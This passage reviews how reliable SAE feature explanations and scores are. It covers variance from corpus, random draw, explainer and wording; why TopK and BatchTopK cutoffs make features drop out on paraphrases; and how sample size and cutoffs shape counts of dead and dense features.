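| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini | 266 / 256 |
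| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases | 267 / 256 |
| SAE | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, standard ReLU | Target of about 250 |

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment changed one choice and left the others at their defaults, so the study is closer to five ablations with a joint analysis than to a factorial experiment. Testing every combination would have taken 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 480 versions of the pipeline. The study's additive model has no terms for interactions.

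The study also used fixed activation cutoffs (0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus) and a fixed target of ten examples per explanation, so its results give no direct evidence of how thresholds or example counts affect scores. They do show that requiring ten activating examples instead of one would shrink the sample, from 258 features to 143 for Pythia on the Pile and from 244 to 130 for Apertus.

### Which choices moved the scores

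This table gives each choice's share of the variance, in percent, for Pythia and then Apertus.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

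In both models, the four pipeline choices together explain more of the variance in every score than the SAE does. Corpus and draw usually matter most, and the choice between two explainers of similar size matters much less.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Each row adds up to about 100 without any share for differences between features, although the model includes a term for them. The percentages are therefore shares of the variation due to the five choices, and each choice's share of all variation in scores is unknown. The paper's main text also gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores.

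The shares also don't measure how far an SAE's average score moves. For simulation on Pythia, the variance of that average is about 16 times as large between draws as between corpora, yet draws have a 50% share and corpora 38%. The shares probably include changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the average.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of variation, but this may not hold for pipelines in which fuzzing works better. Their average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, when guessing would score 0.5, and a test that barely works for any feature cannot rank features consistently. Paulo and colleagues had median fuzzing scores of around 0.76.

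### An odd pattern in the random draws

The draws had the largest effect on simulation and purity, and their averages follow a strange pattern.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

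If every feature had its own random set of examples, chance differences would mostly cancel out, and the average simulation score across 239 features should vary by around 0.02 from draw to draw. Instead, it ranges over 0.65. The two models have entirely different features, yet their averages rise and fall together. Something about each draw must have affected all features in the same way. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100, so that some draws had a wider mix of activation strengths than others.

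The explanations hardly changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the instability in scores comes from the test passages.

The fixed cutoffs may have contributed too. In the corpus experiment, 115 of the 258 active Pythia features had fewer than ten activating passages on the Pile, too few to fill a pool of 100. If the features in the draw experiment were similar, many draws must have repeated the same few passages or included inactive ones. A higher minimum could then have changed the study's largest source of variance.

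### Whether differences between features survive

To find out whether a feature that scores well under one setting also scores well under another, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the setting changes. Near 0, a feature's score under one setting says almost nothing about its score under another. The estimates for Pythia and Apertus are:

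| Choice changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Score differences between features largely persist when the wording changes, except in fuzzing. They persist less consistently when the explainer changes, and hardly at all when the corpus or draw changes. After paraphrasing, about nine of the ten Pythia features with the best detection scores were still in the top ten. When features were ranked by simulation score, the top tens from two draws had fewer than one feature in common on average, about what chance would produce.

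Changing the corpus can reveal a real difference in what a feature responds to. One Pythia feature had explanations about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but about computer viruses on GitHub code. Explanations of an Apertus feature changed from titles and headings on the Pile to the passive voice on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text, and they attribute this to noise.

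The small size of the tests could explain much of that noise. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages, so its score can change only in steps of 0.05. In the draw experiment, features' scores differed by about that much. For simulation, the published prompt specifies one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for every token. If the scores came from that prompt, each correlation was calculated from only a few numbers.

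Chen found much better agreement between features' scores on two very different sets of passages, Neuronpedia's and web text, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 49 features. Reliability is therefore not always near zero, although this result also comes from one scorer and one SAE.

### Nine scores for each feature

Disagreement between scores can also help diagnose a single feature. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE, an interactive tool for this purpose, and tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has three explanations, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, for nine scores per feature.

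If one explanation scores much worse than the other two, that explanation is probably at fault. If all three have high detection scores and low fuzzing scores, they probably describe the right context but miss which tokens matter. If all nine scores are low, the cause is harder to identify, because the feature may have no pattern or all three explainers may have missed it. DECODE therefore shows the examples to a human expert, who decides which is the case.

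The comparison between explainers varies the inputs as well as the model. Llama received 20 examples, five from each of four activation quantiles, while the other two explanations came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs. When Llama's explanation differs from those two, the cause may be the examples rather than the model.

DECODE has no category for failures caused by example selection. It attributes a failure to the SAE if a feature's examples have no coherent pattern ("noisy activation") or if two features split one concept arbitrarily, and to the explainer if the explanations miss a pattern in the wording or in the context. Three experts each labelled some features by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. In all three sets of labels, noisy activation accounted for 43% to 46% of features and each explainer failure for 7% or less.

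Some of the noisy features could be like the food feature that Paulo and colleagues described, whose strongest examples had a clear pattern that Llama missed in a random sample. An expert who sees examples from the whole range might call such a feature noisy and recommend retraining the SAE, even though different examples would have produced a good explanation. Kim and colleagues did not measure how the diagnoses change with other settings.

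The totals also depend on few human judgements, since each expert gave final labels by hand to only 85 to 106 features. Against a reference set of 233 features, the experts' labels had an F1, averaged over the categories, of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's labels.

One of the three experts ignored the nine scores, another reported that they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement. A rule based on DECODE's default thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained. This may be partly because the rule accepted features with an average score above 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

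Features can split a pattern arbitrarily even when every explainer scores highly on them. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The explanation of each feature was accurate, and an expert noticed the split only by comparing the two.

### A gap smaller than the spread

The average simulation scores for Pythia show how pipeline settings could mislead someone comparing SAEs.

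| What changes | Lowest average | Highest average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.602 (Matryoshka) | 0.756 (standard) | 0.154 |
| Corpus | 0.567 (GitHub code) | 0.705 (the Pile) | 0.138 |
| Draw | −0.124 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| Wording | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.036 |
| Explainer | 0.740 (Gemini Flash) | 0.753 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.013 |

On the Pile, the standard SAE scores 0.756 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.682, a gap of 0.074. Moving from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the BatchTopK SAE's score by 0.138. If the standard SAE's score drops by the same amount, it will be 0.618 on code. Suppose one paper tests the standard SAE on code and another tests the BatchTopK SAE on the Pile. A reader comparing the two papers would then conclude that BatchTopK is better by 0.064.

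Real papers often differ in more than the corpus. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows GPT-4 five of the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly, each 64 tokens long and taken from OpenWebText. Van der Ben and colleagues show Gemini Flash the top ten, which are 32 tokens long and usually come from the Pile. Readers could infer very little about the SAEs from a difference of 0.07 between scores from these two pipelines.

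### Does a shared pipeline solve the problem?

One solution is to score all SAEs with the same pipeline, as SAEBench does, so that any effect that raises or lowers every SAE's score equally cancels out. With 250 features per SAE, the gap of 0.074 has a standard error of about 0.024, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Although the SAE accounts for only 2% of the variance, the comparison can still be reliable because averaging over many features removes most of the noise in individual scores.

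In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's explanation test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be due to the seed.

If each SAE variant is trained only once, even a reliably measured difference between two of them may disappear when both are retrained. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and the explanation score was not one of them.

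Interactions are a more basic problem for the shared pipeline. Let $A_a$ be the effect of SAE $a$, $P_p$ the effect of pipeline $p$, and $I_{ap}$ their interaction:

$$Y_{ap} = \mu + A_a + P_p + I_{ap}$$

The difference between two SAEs under the same pipeline is

$$Y_{1p} - Y_{2p} = (A_1 - A_2) + (I_{1p} - I_{2p})$$

The pipeline's own effect $P_p$ cancels, but the interaction does not. If the interaction is large enough and favours the weaker SAE, the ranking reverses. In the Pythia example, this would happen if using code instead of the Pile lowered the standard SAE's score by more than 0.212 and the BatchTopK SAE's by 0.138. Both papers could then use code, which would make the comparison fair, and get the opposite ranking from the one on the Pile. Van der Ben and colleagues tested the BatchTopK SAE on several corpora but not the standard SAE, so their data cannot rule this out.

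The effect of example selection probably depends on the type of SAE. In the Apertus SAEs, about 6.2% of the standard SAE's features are active on a typical token, compared with 0.24% of the BatchTopK SAE's. An average feature in the standard SAE is therefore active about 26 times as often, and its top ten examples cover much less of its range. As a result, the same selection rule gives the explainer different evidence about the two SAEs.

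Similar interactions occur between properties of the SAEs themselves. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses one pipeline to score 90 SAEs, which cover five architectures at six sparsity levels in three language models. Overall, SAEs with better explanation scores are somewhat better for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature (rank correlation 0.30). The correlation is 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and −0.22 at 520. With 15 SAEs at each level, the negative value could be chance, but studies of different sparsity levels could easily have reached different conclusions.

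A variance decomposition also cannot detect a flaw in a part of the pipeline that every setting shares. Chen found such a flaw in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, where inactive passages had 3.6 highlighted tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of highlighted tokens in the inactive passages, and only counted highlights, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that read the explanations.

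This flaw does not seem to have changed the results that Chen could check. After Chen removed the difference in highlighting, the average score from Llama 3.1 70B stayed almost the same. The gap between two Gemma SAEs of different widths, published as 0.03, changed by only 0.004. This is evidence against an interaction, but only for one pair of SAEs and one pipeline choice.

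## Features that drop out at the SAE's own cutoff

Researchers make all of these pipeline choices after the SAE has set most activations to exactly zero, so the SAE's cutoff determines which passages they can find for a feature. If a feature is just above the cutoff in one passage and just below it in another with the same meaning, only the first can appear among its examples, and the label will look more reliable than it is.

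### Testing features on similar texts

A feature's activating examples show where it is active, but not which similar texts it misses. If all the examples are harmful requests, the feature may be active on every harmful request or on only one in ten. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

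They collect 15 examples per feature, as SAEBench does: the ten strongest and five sampled with weighting by activation. Each example is an activating token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini reads the examples, with the active tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common. It gets no written explanation of the feature, because in early trials explanations made the new texts less likely to activate it. Sensitivity is the share of the ten texts on which the feature is active. Activation strength doesn't affect the score, so the SAE's own cutoff serves as the firing threshold. With ten texts, the standard error for a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.5 is 0.16.

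Tian and colleagues test a feature only if it has 15 examples and still activates on at least 90% of them after they are shortened. Otherwise, a feature could score badly just because the test texts are short. This filter removed 51% of features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with a million, so the results mostly describe simpler and more common features.

In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed the filter, and 1,347 of those had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of the 1,347 also had high sensitivity, but 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, 23 had 0.2 or lower, and eight were not active on any of their ten texts, which a researcher could not have learned from reading only those features' examples.

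To check whether poor generation caused the failures, human annotators rated 62 generated texts that had not activated their feature, without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Poor generation is therefore an unlikely explanation for most failures. However, the annotators, like the generator, judged similarity from activating examples. For the "can't" feature that Han and colleagues studied, both the annotators and the generator might accept a text with "won't".

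In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the token meant to activate the feature, and 1.5% began with that token. An activation can depend only on the token itself and the text before it, so these texts provided little context. Most still activated the feature, but they failed more often than the other texts. Tian and colleagues say the lack of context may explain the result for three of the eight features with zero sensitivity.

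### How TopK drops a feature

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, look for a cause in the SAE's selection rule. (This is a different group from the one that tested explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons.) A TopK SAE computes a score for every feature, the weighted sum from its encoder, and keeps the $k$ highest. An invented example with $k = 3$ shows what can go wrong:

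| Feature | Score on original | Score on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| B | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| C | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.10 |

C is active on the original but not on the paraphrase, even though its score rose. D's score rose more, so D took third place. In a ReLU SAE, where the cutoff is always zero, C would hardly have changed.

A feature's margin is its distance above the cutoff:

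$$m_i = a_i - a_{(k+1)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's score and $a_{(k+1)}$ is the highest score that TopK rejects. C has a margin of 0.02 and A has a margin of 3.00. A feature drops out of the top $k$ when its margin falls below zero, either because its own score fell or because another feature's score rose. The SAEs in this study also apply ReLU after the selection, so a feature in the top $k$ is still inactive if its score is negative. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, accounts for this by measuring a selected feature's margin from the larger of $a_{(k+1)}$ and zero.

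Li found that TopK can select different features even when the text stays the same. Li set one active feature to zero and checked which features TopK selected in the next layer. In five public pairs of SAEs, the selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When Li weakened the feature by 10% instead, the selection changed in 19% to 25% of cases.

When the TopK selection changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's SAE activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because they fade out gradually instead of falling from the cutoff value to zero. Li also found that the features entering and leaving the TopK selection imply a larger change than the language model itself makes, so the SAE's cutoff can exaggerate small changes in the model.

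### Nine combinations of width and k

Huang and colleagues tested TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small on passages that GPT-4o had paraphrased, after manually checking that each paraphrase kept the meaning. For each passage, they averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens and gave the SAE the resulting vector. They called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample, and common if it was active on at least half.

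Researchers who train larger SAEs often increase both the width (the number of features) and $k$. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 features with $k = 32$ to 12,288 with $k = 128$, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. To separate the effects of width and $k$, they trained three SAEs for each of nine combinations of the two.

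| Setting | Mean sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| $k$ = 32 | 0.645 |
| $k$ = 64 | 0.591 |
| $k$ = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

Increasing $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 0.148, while average sensitivity differed by at most 0.019 across widths. At the largest width, the same increase in $k$ reduced reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing $k$ only by reconstruction error would therefore lead a researcher to the setting with the least reliable rare features.

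Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding near the cutoff, since a larger $k$ moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores tend to be closer together. They call a passage "near-cutoff" if the last selected score and the first rejected one differ by less than 0.01, and the share of such passages rose from 10% to 54% as $k$ increased. The 0.01 threshold is their own choice, and SAEs score on different scales, so the share is a poor way to compare models. For example, an SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B had 74% near-cutoff passages and a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.93, while one for Gemma 2 9B had 19% and 0.65.

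They also chose the frequency bands. In the SAE with 12,288 features and $k = 128$, 74% of the features that were ever active fall below the rare band, and the averages exclude them because they have too few examples. A feature active on 1% of inputs counts as rare here, but Paulo and colleagues found that most of their features were active on less than 0.1% of the data.

A fixed frequency band also includes different features as $k$ changes. The average feature is active on at most a fraction $k$ divided by the width of inputs. With 12,288 features, that limit is 0.26% for $k = 32$ and 1.04% for $k = 128$. A larger $k$ therefore moves features up into the rare band, and these added features may cause some of the fall in sensitivity. Quadrupling the width divides the average frequency by four but hardly changed sensitivity. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it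 out, because width could have a second effect that cancels the first.

Tian and colleagues found a different pattern in 29 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among SAEs of the same width, those with more active features had higher sensitivity. These SAEs use JumpReLU, but the trends were broadly similar in smaller SAEs of seven types, including TopK.

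The choice of examples may explain the conflict over $k$. Tian and colleagues start mainly from each feature's strongest activations. A larger $k$ lowers the cutoff, so those activations clear it by a wider margin. Huang and colleagues start from every passage on which a feature is active, and a larger $k$ adds passages where the feature barely clears the cutoff. Raising $k$ could therefore make strong activations more reliable and the average activation less reliable. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show whether this is right.

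### Margins and dropouts

To test whether margins predict dropouts, Huang and colleagues divided the selected features into eight equal groups by their margin on the original passage.

| Margin on the original | Share that dropped out on the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.16 to 0.34 | 89.6% |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 20.3% |
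| 2.10 to 4.47 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% |

About half the selected features dropped out, and those with small margins nearly always did. Even a margin of 0.5, fifty times the near-cutoff mark, did little to prevent this. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 295 passage pairs times 128 selected features, so they seem to include features of every frequency, and possibly some with negative scores that were never active.

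Ranking all cases by margin avoids having to choose groups or a threshold. This ranking predicted dropouts with an AUC of 0.728 in the main layer and between 0.747 and 0.850 in six others. The eight groups alone would imply an AUC of about 0.90, so the 0.728 was probably calculated on a different set of cases. If that set contains only rare features, margins predict their dropouts less well than the table suggests.

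The pattern also appears in a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own fixed threshold and can't be displaced by other features. Among the 10% of cases closest to the threshold, 62% dropped out, compared with 1.5% among the 10% furthest from it. Any cutoff makes the activations just above it unreliable, and with TopK the cutoff also changes from one input to the next.

### Training features to keep their rank

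Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce dropouts by adding a penalty during training. For each feature $i$ that is active on a passage, they compare its score on the paraphrase $x'$ with $B(x')$, a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\big]$$

The penalty is zero if the feature beats these rivals by at least $\gamma$, which they set to 0.01, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. On passages not used to choose the method or its settings, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888.

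The gain was larger on the passages used to choose the settings, where the score rose from 0.585 to 0.707. The same unmodified SAEs scored 0.585 on those passages and 0.467 on the other collection, a bigger difference than the 8.8 points gained from the penalty. The method worked less well for other models, raising the score by 1.7 points for Qwen and lowering it by 0.8 for Gemma.

A more direct approach was to train the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff. This halved the share of passages near the cutoff, but sensitivity fell to 0.428 and reconstruction error quadrupled. The successful method left that share unchanged, so the share is a poor guide to whether a change in training has helped.

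In a separate measurement, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5% with the penalty. In a control that used paraphrases of unrelated passages, the share of rare features that were active rose almost as much, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain may therefore come from features being active more often in general.

It is also odd that features active on at most 5% of inputs are active on 45% of unrelated passages. A likely reason is that the SAE learned from single tokens, while the test uses averages over whole passages. A researcher who studies features token by token can't assume that the features have the same sensitivity as in this test.

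### When the cutoff depends on the batch

With BatchTopK, whether a feature is active also depends on activations at other tokens. The method, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, which amounts to one cutoff for the whole batch. For example, a feature with an activation of 2.0 at some token is active if the batch's cutoff is 1.9, but inactive if the same token is in a batch with more large activations and a cutoff of 2.1. The cutoff should be fairly stable across large, well-mixed batches, but it could change a lot if a batch is small or comes from a single source.

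As a result, two researchers could run the same SAE on the same text and count different numbers of activations because they divided the text into batches differently. After training, a single threshold usually replaces the ranking, which avoids this problem. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the smallest surviving activation over many batches. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that a single threshold can be too high for some features and too low for others.

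Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, needed stable counts of how often pairs of features are active together, and therefore fitted a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature on 5 million tokens. The threshold makes the feature active as often as it was under BatchTopK, as closely as possible:

$$P(a_i > \theta_i) = P(\text{BatchTopK selects } i)$$

With a fitted threshold $\theta_i$, a feature's activity at a token no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Matching the rates ensures that the threshold adds as many tokens as it removes, but it may still pick different tokens from BatchTopK. The threshold also keeps BatchTopK's original bias. BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to every feature in a batch, so each $\theta_i$ must lie within the range of the batch cutoffs. If that range is too high for a feature, its fitted threshold will be too high as well.

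### When a paraphrase removes what the feature detects

A feature that drops out on a paraphrase may be working correctly. The "buff" feature that Paulo and colleagues described should become inactive when "film buff" becomes "film enthusiast". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features encode wording that a paraphrase changes. In one of their examples, the paraphrase omits the original's opening words, "Story highlights", so a feature for news-page headings should drop out.

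How much this matters depends on how many features respond to wording. *Beyond Token Scale* sampled 1,000 features from a BatchTopK SAE and found that 17.2% had a stable meaning or function that no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain. The other 82.8% include both word detectors and features with no clear pattern. Under a much stricter definition, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts 1.48% of features in GPT-2 small as responding to a single token.

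Features that seem abstract can depend on a few words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the features that best separated reasoning from other text. Inserting a few associated tokens, such as "wait", into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the model, layer and data set. This selection method favours common cue words, so the percentages don't apply to SAE features in general.

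However, words lost in paraphrasing can't explain every case where a feature drops out. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features with labels about content that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features can hardly depend on one English word, yet they were inactive on 7% to 15% of English paraphrases, depending on the layer. Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active on earlier tokens.

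In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) kept a word fixed and changed the text before it, for example from "shovel" to "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun dropped out. Among the dropped features that had also been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun, so the added adjective had not strongly suppressed them. Bolik and colleagues point out that some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because any new feature for "yellow" has to replace another.

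The dropouts that Huang and colleagues examined individually also seem to have fallen just below the cutoff. Among 49 rare features that lost their place, the median rank on the paraphrase was 158 out of 12,288, only 30 places too low. A feature that had lost its only trigger would probably fall much further, although averaging over a passage reduces the effect of removing any one word. A better test would paraphrase the passage but keep the words on which the feature is active. Tian and colleagues come closer to this, because their method shows the generator which tokens are active and requires it to preserve what they share. Their few features with near-zero sensitivity are therefore harder to dismiss than a dropout on an ordinary paraphrase.

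## Counting dead, dense, stable and single-token features

If a feature rarely passes the SAE's cutoff, a researcher may never see it fire and will then count it as dead. Papers also count features that are dense (active on a large share of tokens), stable (found again when the SAE is retrained) or single-token (responding to one token). Each count depends on a cutoff and a sample, and most change a lot when either changes. Comparisons between SAEs can be more reliable than the counts themselves. If one SAE has more stable features than another at every reasonable cutoff, the choice of cutoff matters less.

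### Dead or only rare

Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of RedPajama. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired. In passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired, even in 256-token passages. So at least 14% of the features looked dead in the short RedPajama passages but fired on the Pile.

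The size of the sample matters too. If a feature fires with probability $p$ at each token, independently of other tokens, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A feature that fires once per million tokens has a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but only a 0.005% chance in 10 million. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) use 100,000 tokens in *Llama Scope*, a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They consider it satisfactory if about 10% of features are inactive, and say that the inactive features include very rare ones as well as possible training failures. A sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to tell the two apart.

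Other definitions of dead features differ just as widely. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and warns that counts from a single batch are noisy because rare but meaningful features often look dead. Li uses 10 million tokens and found at most three dead features out of 16,384. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, uses 20 training batches in a row.

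| Work | Tokens without an activation | Chance that a one-in-a-million feature looks dead |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 100,000 | 90% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | About 164,000 | 85% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 0.005% |
| Li | 10 million | 0.005% |
| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* | 10 to 50 million | 0.005% or less |

Li and Gerasimov and colleagues apply their definitions of dead features during training. Features that count as dead get an extra training signal, which pushes them to represent whatever the active features have missed. A short window therefore inflates the dead count and also sends this signal to features that are rare but not dead, which could pull them away from what they already represent.

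The formula underestimates the chance of missing features that fire in bursts. A feature for a chess opening might fire ten times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If it averages one activation per million tokens but fires in bursts of ten, a sample of 10 million tokens contains one burst on average, and the chance of missing the feature entirely is 37%.

Sample size hardly affects whether some features look dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) models a feature's score as a varying signal plus a fixed shift. If the shift is negative enough, the score never rises above zero. With a normally distributed signal, a feature is likely to look dead in 10,000 samples if its shift is more than 3.7 standard deviations below zero. For a million samples the threshold is 4.8, so the predicted death rate barely changes.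 A feature shifted ten standard deviations below zero is dead in any realistic sample. But the normal distribution is a poor model of features like the chess feature, which is inactive almost everywhere and strongly active on one topic. A count of dead features includes both kinds, and repeating the count on a much larger sample would show roughly how many are only rare.

Paulo and colleagues also found that 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features fired no more than 200 times on RedPajama, compared with only about 10% in one with 16,000. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data, and the drop in its share from 30% to 15% on the Pile supports this. But some of the gap between the two SAEs would appear anyway. If both have 60 active features per token, the average feature fires about 4,600 times in the larger SAE and 37,000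 times in the smaller one, so more of the larger SAE's features will fall below any fixed count.

### Dense features

He and colleagues try to keep features that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the total, because they expect an SAE with too many such features to be hard to interpret. However, their SAEs can't exceed this limit once trained. If an SAE has $F$ features and an average of $L$ are active per token, the share of features that fire on more than a fraction $c$ of tokens is always less than

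$$\frac{L}{cF}$$

With 50 active features per token, at most 500 features can be active on more than 10% of tokens. That is 1.5% of the features in the SAEs with 32,768 features and 0.4% in those with 131,072. An SAE can therefore meet the target whether or not its dense features are meaningful.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the same 10% cutoff but argue that dense features are often useful to the model. Their main evidence is a retraining experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of non-dense features did not have this effect. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as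 the old one.

They used a 10% cutoff to choose which directions to remove, but they report the whole distribution of firing frequencies, so the result doesn't depend on counting features above a single cutoff. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This tendency grows with firing frequency, and measuring it requires no cutoff. Neither result shows that every dense feature has a meaning. A model's activations could vary constantly along some direction that nobody can describe, and an SAE would still need features to reconstruct that variation.

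To find out what dense features do, Sun and colleagues sorted them into categories, each with its own cutoff.

| Category | What the features track | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, whatever it is | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way |
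| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

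Sun and colleagues describe these cutoffs as reasonable for illustration. The categories cover less than half of the dense features, and looser cutoffs would cover more. The evidence that dense features are meaningful is therefore strongest where they also changed the model. For example, removing the direction of one nullspace feature greatly changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, although removing some others did almost nothing.

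The frequency cutoff also affects which categories appear. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet features, but only 21 fire on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues individually list seven of these dense features, which fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, so none would count as dense at a cutoff of 20%.

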